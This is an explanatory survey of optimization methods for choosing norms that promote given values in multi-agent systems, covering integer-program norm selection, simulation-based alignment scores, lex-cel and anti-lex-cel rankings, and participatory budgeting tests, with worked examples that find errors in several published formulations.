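# Optimization methods for choosing and designing norms that promote given values

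## What it means to optimize a norm system for values

Optimizing a norm system for values means finding the set of rules that best promotes stated values, such as equality or safety. The rules govern a group of agents, which may be people, robots or programs. A human designer supplies the values, the candidate rules and a way to score how well the rules promote the values, and an algorithm searches for the best-scoring set. Most of the work comes from research on multi-agent systems, the part of computer science that studies many such agents in a shared environment. The test cases are mostly small, such as taxes in a simulated society of 200, entry rules at a border and litter on a footpath.

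### Norms and values

A norm here is a rule, imposed by a designer or an authority, that obliges, permits, prohibits or prices an action. In his doctoral thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection*, Serramia Amoros (2021) writes a norm as an operator (obligation, permission or prohibition) applied to an action in a context. His running example is a game in which an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. A designer could oblige, permit or prohibit throwing the garbage aside, so this one action yields three candidate norms. Norms that price an action also contain numbers. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) treat a tax as a norm with a fixed form and rates still to be chosen, and they call such norms parametric.

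A norm system (some papers say "normative system") is the set of norms in force together. The set has its own name because norms interact. For example, a permission to throw the garbage aside conflicts with an obligation to carry it to the bin, and a fine for tax evasion does nothing if the authorities never catch evaders.

A value is a general standard by which people judge actions or outcomes. Montes and Sierra follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that hold across situations. Because values are this general, they have no built-in unit of measurement. Equality, for example, may mean spreading wealth more evenly in tax policy and splitting the chores evenly at home. Someone has to decide what a value means in a particular setting before any computation can start, and Montes and Sierra give that job to the designer.

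Most societies care about several values and rank them differently. A value system is a set of values and an order of preference among them. Serramia Amoros requires an order that compares every pair of values but allows ties. In the garbage game, the two values are civility and timeliness. He points out that an emergency service, which may care more about arriving on time, could reasonably want a different rule about garbage than a neighbourhood would.

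The word "norm" causes confusion because sociologists and many computer scientists also use it for conventions, patterns of behaviour that spread through a population until most members follow them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives queuing in public places as an example of a social norm and notes that norms may emerge from repeated interaction without anyone writing them down. An optimizer cannot choose a convention, because no authority issues one. It can only choose imposed rules, and the population's habits may or may not change in response.

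Some imposed norms are unbreakable, or "regimented" in the technical literature, meaning that the designer makes the forbidden action impossible. A trading website can do this by refusing bids below the minimum. Other norms leave the action available and rely on detection and sanctions. Montes and Sierra suggest that an unbreakable norm is just a sanctioned norm with a detection probability of 1. This seems true only if the sanction is also heavy enough to deter, because an agent who faces a trivial fine every time can go on paying it. To optimize norms that rely on sanctions, a designer also needs some model of when agents will disobey.

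### The common problem

Montes and Sierra state the task in a form general enough to cover nearly all the methods in this field:

N* = arg max A(N, V), over all N in F

Here V is the set of values, F is the set of norm systems the designer is willing to consider, and A(N, V) is the alignment score, which measures how well norm system N serves those values. The solution N* is the norm system in F with the highest score. Methods differ in which norm systems they include in F and how they obtain A.

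One kind of family consists of subsets of a list of candidate norms written by the designer. Every subset free of conflicts and redundancies, which Serramia Amoros calls sound, is a possible answer. The seven candidates in his garbage game give 2⁷ = 128 subsets, including unsound ones, which is few enough to check by hand. Fifty candidates give more than a quadrillion, so for lists of that size he uses an integer program, a standard optimization format with a yes-or-no variable for each norm.

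The other kind of family keeps the norms fixed and varies the numbers in them. Montes and Sierra's simulated society has four norms containing twelve numbers: a tax rate for each fifth of the population by wealth, a share of the common fund for each fifth, the probability of catching an evader, and the size of the fine. The five shares must add up to 1, so only eleven of the numbers can be chosen independently. Because these numbers are continuous, their possible settings can't all be listed, so Montes and Sierra search by simulating the society under one setting after another.

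With either family, "optimal" means only the best within F. If the designer never thought of an inheritance tax, selecting norms from the list or adjusting the income tax rates cannot produce one.

### Scores judged from a norm's content

The alignment score can come from reading the norms. For each norm and each value, someone supplies a promotion degree between -1 and 1, which records how far the norm's content supports the value. The score of a norm system is then a weighted sum:

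A(N, V) = the sum, over every norm n in N and every value v in V, of w(v) × p(n, v)

where p(n, v) is the promotion degree and w(v) is a weight that grows with the value's rank.

In earlier papers Serramia and his colleagues took the promotion degrees as given. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) object in *Value alignment* that this method doesn't explain how much a norm supports a value. The thesis derives the degrees from two judgements of each action, how praiseworthy it is to perform and how praiseworthy it is to skip, both from -1 to 1. For example, throwing the garbage aside gets -0.8 and 0.8 for civility, because it may hit someone, and 1 and -1 for timeliness. In the simplest version of the method, the promotion degree of obliging an action is half the first judgement minus the second, and the degree of prohibiting it is the same number with the sign reversed. Prohibiting the throw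 therefore gets 0.8 for civility and -1 for timeliness. With a weight of 1 on each value, the prohibition scores -0.2, so a society that cares equally about both should leave it out. This answers part of the objection by deriving the degrees, although the judgements of actions are still inputs.

Scoring this way is useful because it needs no model of the society, and a legislature deciding on border rules will often not have a reliable one. It also lets anyone who dislikes the result find the number that led to it and argue about that number.

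A deeper reason is that some moral standards seem to apply to acts and omissions themselves. Serramia Amoros describes an agent who comes upon injured people at an accident and does nothing. He argues that a theory which locates value only in the effects of actions performed gives no grounds for criticising this inaction. (A theory that evaluated the resulting state would take into account the untreated injuries, but not the fact that someone stood by.) His other case is giving to charity, which philosophers call supererogatory because it is good to do and hardly wrong to omit. He offers a second formula under which permitting such an act promotes solidarity and making it obligatory adds nothing. A score that counted only the money reaching charities would tend to favour compulsion.

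### Scores measured from outcomes

Montes and Sierra reject the whole procedure of reading a norm to see what it supports. On their view the support has to be an empirical finding about what happens once the norm is in place. They get the score in four steps:

1. The designer writes a value function over states, a formula f that grades any state of the simulated society from -1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly for it).
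2. The computer runs the society under norm system N for a fixed number of steps.
3. It applies f to the final state.
4. It repeats this many times, because chance plays a part, and averages the grades.

In symbols, A(N, v) = E[f(final state under N)], where E is the expected value. Sierra, Osman and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar score that covers every step of a run. They treat a norm as a change in the effects of actions. For example, a payday adds the full salary to a worker's money without taxes, but only 80% of it under a 20% income tax. Their score averages how strongly an agent prefers each new state to the previous one, over all steps of the sampled runs. A score based only on the final state leaves out a famine that ends one step earlier, and Montes and Sierra accept that a designer might prefer to average f over every state visited, or to use its worst value.

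The best argument for measuring a rule's effects is that they often come about through behaviour that the rule does not mention. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of traffic collisions. A designer who wants fewer collisions cannot usefully prohibit them, because no driver fully controls whether one happens. The designer has to regulate something else, such as speed. Whether a given speed limit prevents collisions is an empirical question that cannot be answered by reading the limit.

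A further reason to use simulation is that norms interact. In the tax society, separate norms set the fine for evasion and the probability of catching evaders. If that probability is zero, the fine has no effect however large it is, and a simulation shows this. In a weighted sum, each norm contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, so a fine that is never imposed counts as much as one that is, unless the designer foresaw the problem and ruled out that combination.

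Montes and Sierra describe their approach as consequentialist, meaning that it judges norms by their results, and Serramia and colleagues' as implicitly deontological, meaning that it judges by the character of the rule or act. The second label is only partly accurate. The numbers do come from the character of acts, but the optimizer adds them up, so enough timeliness can outweigh a breach of civility, which a strict deontologist would not accept. Serramia Amoros shares the worry that adding utilities favours quantity over quality, and gives it as one motive for the methods in his thesis that work from rankings without numbers.

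### A case where the two scores disagree

An invented village has four households with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. It must raise 32 coins to pay an outside contractor, and equality is the only value at stake. One proposed norm charges each household 8 coins, and another charges each household 32% of its coins. A reviewer who reads the two texts gives the first a promotion degree of 0.8, because everybody pays the same, and the second 0.2.

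The value function that Montes and Sierra chose for equality, 1 - 2G, can measure the outcome. G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one person holds everything.

| Norm | Degree from its wording | Coins afterwards | Gini index | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | none | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
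| 8 coins each | 0.8 | 2, 12, 22, 32 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 32% each | 0.2 | 6.8, 13.6, 20.4, 27.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The equal charge lowers the average from 25 coins to 17 but doesn't change the gaps between households, so inequality rises relative to the average. The two scores rank the norms in opposite order.

If the village meant equality of holdings, the measurement shows that the reviewer's prediction was false. But the reviewer may have meant equal treatment, in which case the Gini index measures the wrong thing and the low score is no objection. The calculation cannot show which of these the village meant.

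Measurement can fail too, by giving the highest score to a norm that anyone who read it would reject. Suppose a third norm orders each household to burn everything above 10 coins. Everyone ends with 10, so the Gini index falls to 0 and the outcome score reaches its maximum of 1, even though 60 of the village's 100 coins have been burned and the contractor is unpaid.

Both methods rely on a human judgement that the optimizer does not check. In Serramia Amoros's method, people judge acts; in Montes and Sierra's, they judge states of the world. If a value concerns harms or shares that rules affect only through people's later behaviour, scoring simulated outcomes seems better, provided the simulation is credible. The case for judging the content of norms is stronger when the value concerns how an authority may treat people, or when no credible simulation exists.

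### From coordination to values

Researchers were computing norms long before they scored them for moral values, at first to keep robots out of each other's way. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied "social laws" that a designer fixes in advance so that programs written by different people can coexist, with mobile robots as their first application. A good law guarantees that an agent can always get from one important state to another, whatever the other agents do. The early theory assumed that agents would obey the laws, as Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged. Later systems created norms while the agents were running. In *IRON*, Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues generated traffic rules for simulated cars, aiming to secure coordination without over-regulating. Ågotnes (2012), in the lecture *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, observed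 that finding a law becomes an optimization problem once laws cost something to implement and the designer has several objectives of different priority. Serramia Amoros dates his own group's version to 2017, when they framed the task as choosing norms from a list but considered only deployment costs and the relations between norms. The group added moral values in 2018.

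## Selecting norms from a list with an integer program

To select norms from a list, the designer gives each candidate norm nᵢ a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the norm goes into the norm system and 0 if it stays out. The designer then writes a formula to maximize and a set of inequalities that rule out bad combinations. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) sets up norm selection this way. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) extends the program to cover norms that work against a value as well as norms that promote it, and reports how long the program takes on lists of up to 5,000 norms.

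Both papers call the result a "linear program". The formula and the inequalities are linear, but an ordinary linear program also lets its variables take fractional values. Suppose a border authority has three interchangeable ways of recording travellers, each worth 1 point, and no two of them may be in force together. A linear program would adopt half of each and score 1.5, while the best whole-number solution is to adopt one and score 1. Requiring each variable to be 0 or 1 makes this an integer program, which is in general much harder to solve. Serramia Amoros uses the accurate name, binary integer program, in his thesis.

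### Three relations between norms

Both papers use the same example, five candidate rules for the border at an international airport:

- n₁ permits all passengers to cross without doing anything further.
- n₂ obliges all passengers to register their passports.
- n₃ obliges all passengers to fill in a form.
- n₄ obliges local passengers to fill in the form.
- n₅ obliges visitors to fill in the form.

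Two norms are exclusive if they are incompatible. For example, n₁ is exclusive with both n₂ and n₃, because officials can't require passengers to register and also let them simply walk through. Two norms are substitutable if either can serve the other's purpose. Passengers could obey both n₂ and n₃, but these norms are substitutable because the authority can learn who is crossing from either one. One norm generalises another if it covers everything the other covers and more, as n₃ does for n₄ and n₅.

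A sound norm system contains no two norms that stand in any of these relations, whether directly or through a chain of them. Each forbidden pair becomes one inequality:

xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1

If both variables were 1, the sum would be 2 and the inequality would fail. The border example has five such pairs: n₁ with n₂, n₁ with n₃, n₂ with n₃, n₃ with n₄, and n₃ with n₅.

The two papers add one more constraint, which forbids selecting all the norms directly below a general one. In this example, it is x₄ + x₅ < 2. A rule for locals plus a rule for visitors amounts to a rule for everyone, so the authority should adopt n₃ instead. This constraint goes beyond the definition of soundness, since n₄ and n₅ aren't related to each other. It also causes a problem when a general norm has only one narrower version on the list, because selecting "fewer than one" means that version can never be chosen. *Optimising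 participatory budget allocation* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2019) fixes this by applying the constraint only where there are at least two narrower versions. The program in Serramia Amoros's thesis omits this constraint.

Together, these inequalities leave ten of the 32 possible subsets: the empty set, the five single norms, and the four pairs that combine n₁ or n₂ with n₄ or n₅.

Neither paper lists n₁ and n₄ as exclusive, which looks like a mistake. n₁ lets everybody cross without doing anything else, while n₄ makes locals fill in a form. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues' reason for calling n₁ and n₃ exclusive applies just as well to the locals. The program avoids only the conflicts that somebody has entered, so its result is "sound" only relative to the designer's list of relations. When a norm conflicts with a general norm, the designer could reduce the risk of missing other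 conflicts by also checking it against narrower versions of that general norm.

Most authorities already have some rules in force. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues add these to the list of candidates. If an existing norm has to stay, they fix its variable at 1. For instance, if passport control is already compulsory and must remain so, n₁ no longer has to be decided. If existing norms may be removed, the program treats them like the new candidates.

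### The three-part objective

The 2018 program maximizes a weighted sum of how many of the proposed norms the system represents, how little it costs, and how well it supports the society's values.

Score = (w_r / R_max) × Σ xᵢ r(nᵢ) + w_c × (y − Σ xᵢ c(nᵢ) / b) + (w_v / V_max) × Σ xᵢ u(nᵢ)

Σ means a sum over all candidate norms. The weights w_r, w_c and w_v lie between 0 and 1 and add to 1.

In the first term, r(nᵢ) is the representation power of a norm, which reflects how many proposals it stands for. A general norm must count for at least as much as its narrower versions. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues offer two ways to calculate it. The first counts the norm plus every norm below it, which gives n₃ a power of 3 and the others 1. The second gives 1 to each norm at the top of a hierarchy and divides that equally among the norms beneath, so n₄ and n₅ get ½ each. If representation is the only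 goal, the first method selects n₃ alone, while the second gives a four-way tie among the pairs. R_max is the total power of the norms that no other norm generalises.

The second term deals with cost, where c(nᵢ) is the cost of norm nᵢ and b is the budget. The cost may include political trouble if someone can quantify it. A separate constraint, Σ c(nᵢ)xᵢ ≤ b, keeps the total cost within the budget. The variable y is 1 if the system contains any norm and 0 if it is empty. Without y, an empty system would get the full score on this term because it costs nothing. The inequalities y ≤ Σ xᵢ ≤ M × y, where M is any number larger than the number of candidates, enforce this definition of y.

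In the last term, u(nᵢ) is the value support of norm nᵢ, the weighted sum of its promotion degrees. V_max is the total value support of all the candidate norms.

The budget serves as both a limit and a divisor, so raising it can change the choice between norms that were already affordable. In one of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues' examples, n₁ costs 6 because an unchecked border may annoy neighbouring countries, n₃ costs 5 and the other three cost 2 each. Representation (by the first method) and cost each have a weight of 0.5. With a budget of 5, n₃ scores only 0.30, while any single rule costing 2 scores 0.40. With a budget of 10, n₃ wins by 0.55 to 0.50. The authority can afford n₃ in both cases, but the larger divisor makes each unit of money matter less. A designer who wants the budget to act only as a limit should divide costs by some other fixed amount.

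### The border example by hand

Serramia and colleagues work through the border example with value support as the only criterion, so w_v = 1. The values are free movement and safety, and the society prefers free movement. They give n₁ a promotion degree of 1 for free movement and -1 for safety, and give the other four norms the reverse. Safety has weight ε₂ and free movement has weight ε₁ + ε₂, where the method draws ε₁ and ε₂ at random from positive numbers.

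The support of n₁ is (ε₁ + ε₂) − ε₂ = ε₁, and the support of each other norm is −(ε₁ + ε₂) + ε₂ = −ε₁. Adding n₄ or n₅ to n₁ therefore lowers the total from ε₁ to 0, so n₁ alone has a higher total than {n₁, n₄} and {n₁, n₅}, the two best answers that Serramia and colleagues report.

The scaling has a second problem. V_max, the support of all five candidates together, is negative (ε₁ − 4ε₁ = −3ε₁). Dividing by it reverses the ranking, so the formula as printed gives the highest scores to the norm systems with the least support.

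The table shows all ten permitted subsets with ε₁ = ε₂ = 1, so free movement has weight 2 and safety has weight 1.

| Norm system | Support, with demotion | After dividing by V_max = -3 | Support, ignoring demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| n₁ | **1** | -0.33 | 2 |
| n₂ | -1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| n₃ | -1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| n₄ or n₅ | -1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| n₁ with n₄ or n₅ | 0 | 0 | **3** |
| n₂ with n₄ or n₅ | -2 | **0.67** | 2 |

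If the formula is read literally, a society that ranks free movement first gets two safety rules and no free movement. The published answer appears only in the last column, where demotion doesn't count. That column is the 2017 version of the example, which had the same five norms, weights of 2 and 1, and no negative degrees. The answer was most likely carried over from that version when negative degrees were added.

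The designer can fix this by dividing by the sum of the supports' absolute values, which is 5 here, or by any other positive constant. Serramia Amoros's thesis avoids the problem by maximizing the unscaled sum. His program also excludes every norm whose own score is 0 or less, which leaves n₁ as the answer.

### Hardness and solving times

A long list has too many subsets to compare them all, and picking norms one at a time can miss the best set. Suppose five equally good norms are arranged in a row and each conflicts with its neighbours. The best choice is the first, third and fifth, but someone who begins with the second can add only one more.

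Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a method able to solve every case quickly would also solve a large family of famously difficult problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof starts from one of those problems, maximum independent set: given some points, with lines joining certain pairs, find the largest set of points in which no two are joined. In the 2018 version the steps are as follows:

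1. Turn every point into a norm and every line into an exclusivity relation.
2. Give every norm a representation power of 1 and a cost of 1.
3. Set the budget equal to the number of norms, so that it never rules anything out.

The sound norm system with the greatest representation is now the largest independent set. Serramia Amoros gives a similar proof for value alignment in which every norm has the same alignment, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the representation or cost terms.

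NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and practical lists may be much easier to solve. Serramia and colleagues generated 27,000 random problems without values and solved them on a desktop computer, with 100 problems for each combination of three list sizes, ten shapes of generalisation hierarchy, three levels of exclusivity and three budgets. The hardest settings took an average of 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000, so the time grew faster than the length of the list.

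Solving times varied mainly with the ratio of generalisation relations to exclusivity relations, and the budget made little difference. Times were close to zero when the ratio was high and rose steeply as it approached zero. Serramia and colleagues explain that selecting a general norm removes its whole hierarchy from consideration, whereas a conflict between two general norms means the solver has to consider the narrower ones. However, their generator produced more exclusivity relations whenever it produced fewer generalisations, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

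They then added values to the hardest setting, in which no norm generalises another. At 5,000 norms, the median time rose from 199 seconds without values to 227 seconds with randomly assigned values. At 500 norms, it stayed at 1.67 seconds. When most norms supported low-ranked values, the large problems took 191 seconds, slightly less than without values, apparently because the solver could discard the weak norms early. They set every promotion degree to 1 in these runs for simplicity. V_max is always positive when there is no demotion, so the runs could not have revealed the scaling error in the border example.

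The solving times suggest that computation won't be the bottleneck for lists of realistic length. Serramia and colleagues cite Parlement et Citoyens, a French website for public consultation on laws, which had gathered 1,411 proposed articles by November 2017. According to Decidim's *The first participatory budgets in the city* (2026), citizens submitted 1,982 proposals in Barcelona's 2020–2023 participatory budgeting round.

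But results on random problems are weak evidence of how hard real rule books would be to solve. In the generated lists, only norms at the top of a hierarchy could conflict, and the costs of the most specific norms were random numbers. Real statutes have exceptions and cross-references, and their conflicts may cluster in a few heavily regulated areas, which could make them easier or harder to solve. The experiments also assume that the inputs are already available. A list of 5,000 norms contains about 12.5 million pairs, any of which might be related, and with the 150 or so values used in the largest runs, it needs roughly 750,000 promotion degrees. Supplying these inputs would take far longer than the four minutes of computing. Serramia and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of relations to future work.

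### Tests on citizens' proposals

The closest thing to a field test comes from participatory budgeting, where residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. A project isn't quite a norm, but the problem of selecting projects has the same form.

In their 2019 paper, Serramia and colleagues reran two pilots from Barcelona, using votes and costs but no moral values. The city had funded projects in order of votes until it could not afford the next one. In the Eixample neighbourhood, which had €500,000 to spend, this selected 17 of 22 projects, with 3,000 votes in total. The integer program reached 3,199 votes by replacing one project, a €112,000 programme of cultural activities with 177 votes, with three others that together cost €125,500 and had 376 votes. In Gràcia the total rose from 1,062 votes to 1,164. These gains are modest, but they were much larger at some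 hypothetical smaller budgets, where one expensive, popular project could use up most of the money.

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, added values to data from Barcelona and Warsaw. They inferred each city's priorities from its spending plans. Barcelona planned to spend €392 million on equality and €28 million on sport, so equality got a weight of 0.19 and sport 0.014. A project's degree of promotion for a value was 1 if the project belonged to the matching category and 0 otherwise. One of their methods chose the set of projects within budget that had the highest product of votes and value alignment. Across Barcelona's ten districts, this set averaged 98.3% of the maximum possible votes and 96.6% of the maximum possible alignment. The figures for Warsaw were similar.

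In the Sants district, the city's method funded five projects, which together reached 60.4% of the possible votes and 24% of the possible alignment. The optimized set reached 98.2% of the votes and 90.5% of the alignment.

Serramia and colleagues conclude that a government can bring in its own values without overriding the voters. This seems too strong for the evidence. No project could score below zero on any value, so adding a project raised voter support and never lowered value alignment. A method that fits more projects into the budget will therefore tend to do well on both. Their own example, pedestrianising a city centre, helps the environment but hinders mobility, and the 0-or-1 scores could not record the harm to mobility. Spending is also a doubtful measure of what a city values, since some services cost more than others. Finally, the tests reran votes already cast, and residents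 might propose and vote differently if they knew the city would select projects this way.

### What a sum cannot express

All these programs assume additivity, meaning that a norm contributes the same amount whatever else is in the system. The score therefore depends on how people divide up the proposals. With the Barcelona weights, an ecology project adds about 0.12. If its supporters split it into two half-size projects, each still counts fully as ecology, and together they add about 0.24 for the same money. Serramia and colleagues deal with this by assuming that nobody could sensibly merge any two proposals on the list.

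Additivity also means that many "mediocre norms", each giving a little support to minor values, can outscore one norm that promotes the value people care about most. *Value-aligned AI*, an undated paper by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, describes this problem.

A sum also fails when norms work only in combination, as tax inspections and a fine for evasion may. Suppose either norm alone scores 0 and the two together score 1. If an additive score correctly gives each norm 0, it also gives the pair 0. Giving each norm 0.5 gets the pair right but overrates each norm alone, so an authority that can afford only one might choose the fine, which deters nobody without inspections.

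A single constraint is sometimes enough. The inequality x_fine ≤ x_inspect forbids the fine unless inspections are also in force. The designer can then give the fine a score of 1 and inspections a score of 0, and every permitted combination comes out right. But this doesn't work if each norm does some good alone and the pair does more than their sum. For example, inspections alone might be worth 0.2, the fine alone 0.1 because some people obey any law, and the two together 0.9. The score then needs a product:

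0.1 x_fine + 0.2 x_inspect + 0.6 (x_fine × x_inspect)

A product of variables isn't linear, but there is a standard way round this. The designer replaces the product with a new variable z, which must be at least 0, and adds three inequalities:

- z ≤ x_fine
- z ≤ x_inspect
- z ≥ x_fine + x_inspect − 1

If either norm is absent, one of the first two constraints forces z to be 0. If both are present, the third constraint forces it to be 1. So z always equals the product, and the program stays linear. The same method can handle norms that interfere with each other, by replacing 0.6 with a negative number.

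Adding products to the thesis version also requires changing its rule that excludes norms scoring 0 or less. With products, the rule can eliminate the best answer, because it removes a fine that is useless alone before the program can consider the pair. The rule makes little difference in an additive program, which would leave out a norm with a negative score anyway, since dropping a norm never makes a sound system unsound.

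Most of the work is in estimating the inputs. Fifty norms need 50 promotion degrees for each value, but they also form 1,225 pairs that could interact, and 19,600 triples if some effects need three norms at once. Most of these interactions may be zero, but somebody has to determine which ones aren't and how large they are. Reading the norms is unlikely to be enough, because how much a fine adds to the effect of inspections depends on how taxpayers respond to both.

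## Turning a ranking of values into weights for norms

Most people can rank free movement against safety, but few could say how many times more they value one than the other. An integer program requires a numerical weight for every norm, so somebody has to convert the ranking into weights. Serramia Amoros writes that decision makers may also struggle to quantify how far a norm promotes a value. He and his colleagues published three methods that avoid these difficulties, in 2018, 2020 and 2023. These methods can choose different norms from the same ranking.

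### Building weights from the bottom up

In their 2018 program, Serramia and colleagues get the weight of a value by adding up the weights of the values just below it:

u(v) = ε + the sum of u over the values immediately below v

Here ε is a random number above 0 and at most 1, which the program draws separately for each value. If every ε were 1, four values in a strict order would get weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The random numbers are meant to prevent ties between sets of values.

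Chance also decides which of two values gets more weight if the society has not compared them. If the society ranks two values equally, the program flips a coin to decide which one to treat as preferred. This is fair over many runs, but an authority that runs the program once gets weights that favor one of the values by chance.

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, show a more serious fault, using a larger version of the border example:

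- n₁ permits everyone to cross the border.
- n₂ obliges everyone to show an identity card.
- n₃ obliges everyone to show a passport.
- n₄ obliges everyone to pass a security check.
- n₅ obliges everyone to fill in a customs form.
- n₆ obliges foreigners to fill in the form.
- n₇ obliges locals to fill in the form.

This time n₁ is exclusive with every other norm. The identity card and the passport are substitutable, and n₅ generalises n₆ and n₇. The society ranks free movement above safety. Only n₁ promotes free movement, and the other six norms promote safety.

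With every ε set to 1, safety has a weight of 1 and free movement has a weight of 2. So n₁ scores 2, while n₃, n₄ and n₅ together score 3. The program therefore selects those three norms, a passport check, a security check and a customs form, even though the society ranks free movement first.

This example slightly overstates the fault in the 2018 method. With random numbers, the three safety norms outscore n₁ only if the ε for free movement is less than twice the ε for safety, which happens in three runs out of four if the draws are uniform. The example also leaves out demotion. In the 2018 border example, n₁ had a degree of -1 for safety and the checks had a degree of -1 for free movement. With those degrees, n₁ scores 2 − 1 = 1 and each check scores 1 − 2 = -1, so n₁ is chosen. But the fault returns if the checks hinder travellers only a little. If their degree for free movement is -0.2,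 each check scores 0.6, and three of them total 1.8, which is more than n₁'s score of 1.

The weights also depend on values that have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose the society adds privacy and thrift to its list, both directly below free movement, and doesn't compare them with safety or with each other. The weight of free movement rises from 2 to 4, and n₁ now beats the three checks even without demotion, although nobody has changed their mind about free movement or safety.

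### Ranking norm systems without prices

The 2020 method asks the decision maker for less. She ranks the values and states, for each norm and value, whether the norm promotes the value, with no degrees. The method then works in four steps, which Serramia and colleagues apply to the border:

1. Replace each value with the set of norms that promote it, and keep the order. The set {n₁} therefore ranks above the set {n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆, n₇}.
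2. Rank the individual norms with lex-cel (short for "lexicographic excellence"), an existing method from social choice theory. For each norm, count how many of the sets at each rank contain it. This gives (1, 0) for n₁ and (0, 1) for each of the others. Compare these counts from the left, as in a dictionary, so that a later number matters only if the earlier ones are equal. n₁ comes first and the six safety norms tie.
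3. Rank the norm systems with anti-lex-cel, which Serramia and colleagues devised. Put norms of equal rank into a class, count how many norms a system contains from each class, and again compare from the left. This gives (1, 2) for {n₁, n₂, n₄}, (1, 0) for {n₁} and (0, 3) for {n₂, n₄, n₅}, and they rank in that order.
4. Choose the highest-ranked sound norm system. {n₁, n₂, n₄} contains conflicts, so the answer is {n₁}.

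Lex-cel strictly needs a ranking of every possible set of norms, but the two values supply only two sets. Serramia and colleagues rank all the remaining sets as tied for last place. Each norm belongs to 63 of them, so this adds the same number to the end of every norm's count and doesn't affect how the norms are ranked.

Anti-lex-cel was designed to satisfy two axioms. Under order dominance, a single norm outranks any set made up entirely of lower-ranked norms. Under size dominance, adding a norm to a norm system always improves it.

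### The weights behind the ranking

To avoid ranking every subset, Serramia and colleagues convert the ranking into a score that an integer program can maximize:

al(N) = the sum, over all classes i, of wᵢ × the number of norms in N from class i

wᵢ = 1 + the combined weight of all the norms in lower classes

The safety norms are in the lowest class, so each has a weight of 1. The weight of n₁ is 1 + 6 = 7. The program maximizes

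7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇

subject to the soundness constraints. It chooses n₁, which scores 7, because no sound set of safety norms scores more than 3.

Each norm is worth one point more than all the norms in lower classes combined, so no number of those norms can make up for losing it. Serramia and colleagues prove that al therefore puts norm systems in the same order as anti-lex-cel.

The cost is that the weights grow very quickly. Let sᵢ be the number of norms in class i, with class 1 at the top and class r at the bottom. The norms below class i are those in class i+1, which weigh sᵢ₊₁ × wᵢ₊₁ in total, and those further down, which weigh wᵢ₊₁ − 1 in total. Adding 1 to the sum of these gives

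wᵢ = wᵢ₊₁ × (1 + sᵢ₊₁)

and repeating this down to the lowest class, whose weight is 1, gives

w₁ = (1 + s₂) × (1 + s₃) × … × (1 + sᵣ)

With ten classes of ten norms, the top weight is 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion. Longer rankings can make it much larger, and there are often more classes of norms than values. With six values in a strict order, a norm can promote any of 63 combinations, and each combination can have its own rank. Fifty norms that each promote a different combination would form fifty classes of one, and the top weight would be 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion.

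Computers can store these numbers exactly, but commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi normally stop once they have shown that an answer is within 0.01% of the best possible score. In the example with ten classes, any answer that includes a top-class norm scores at least 2.4 billion, so the solver may stop while still about 236,000 points short. All fifty norms in the five lowest classes are worth only 161,050 points together, so the solver could leave out every one of them and still report success.

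Setting this tolerance to zero isn't enough, because solvers also treat a variable as a whole number if it is within about 0.00001 of a whole number. For a norm with a weight of 2.4 billion, an error of that size is worth about 24,000 points, which is more than the weight of a norm from the fifth-lowest class.

The designer can use the constraints to shrink the weights. At most three safety norms can be in force together at the border, so a weight of 4 for n₁ would work as well as 7.

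A safer method is to solve one class at a time. The solver first finds the largest possible number of top-class norms, with every norm counting as 1. The designer adds that number as a constraint, and the solver then maximizes the number of norms from the next class, and so on. The constraint should fix the number of norms but leave the choice of norms open. Suppose two top-class norms, a and b, exclude each other, and a also excludes a lower norm c. Fixing a after the first round would rule out c, while requiring only one top-class norm lets the second round find b and c. With ten classes, the solver has to run ten times, but no weight is larger than 1.

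### The axioms that lead to this ranking

*On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to choosing a set of any kind of item based on the items' features. In one example, a head teacher must choose students under an admissions policy that prioritises certain groups.

They also simplify the use of lex-cel by counting directly how many values of each rank a norm promotes, which fixes an error in the 2020 version. Suppose norm a promotes the first and third of three ranked values and norm b promotes only the second. In the 2020 version, {a} must rank both above and below {b}, so the two norms tie. Counting values gives (1, 0, 1) for a and (0, 1, 0) for b, so a correctly comes first.

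The main result of the 2021 paper is a proof that anti-lex-cel is the only way of ranking sets that satisfies four axioms:

- Simple dominance: if one norm ranks above another, the set containing only the first ranks above the set containing only the second.
- Neutrality: renaming the norms makes no difference.
- Size monotonicity: if set S is at least as good as set T, then S with any further norms added is strictly better than T.
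- Independence of the worst elements: if S is strictly better than T, it stays better when T gains any number of norms that rank below everything in S.

Anyone who accepts the ranking of individual norms but dislikes the resulting choice must therefore reject one of these axioms. Simple dominance and neutrality are hard to dispute, but the other two are much less obvious for sets of laws.

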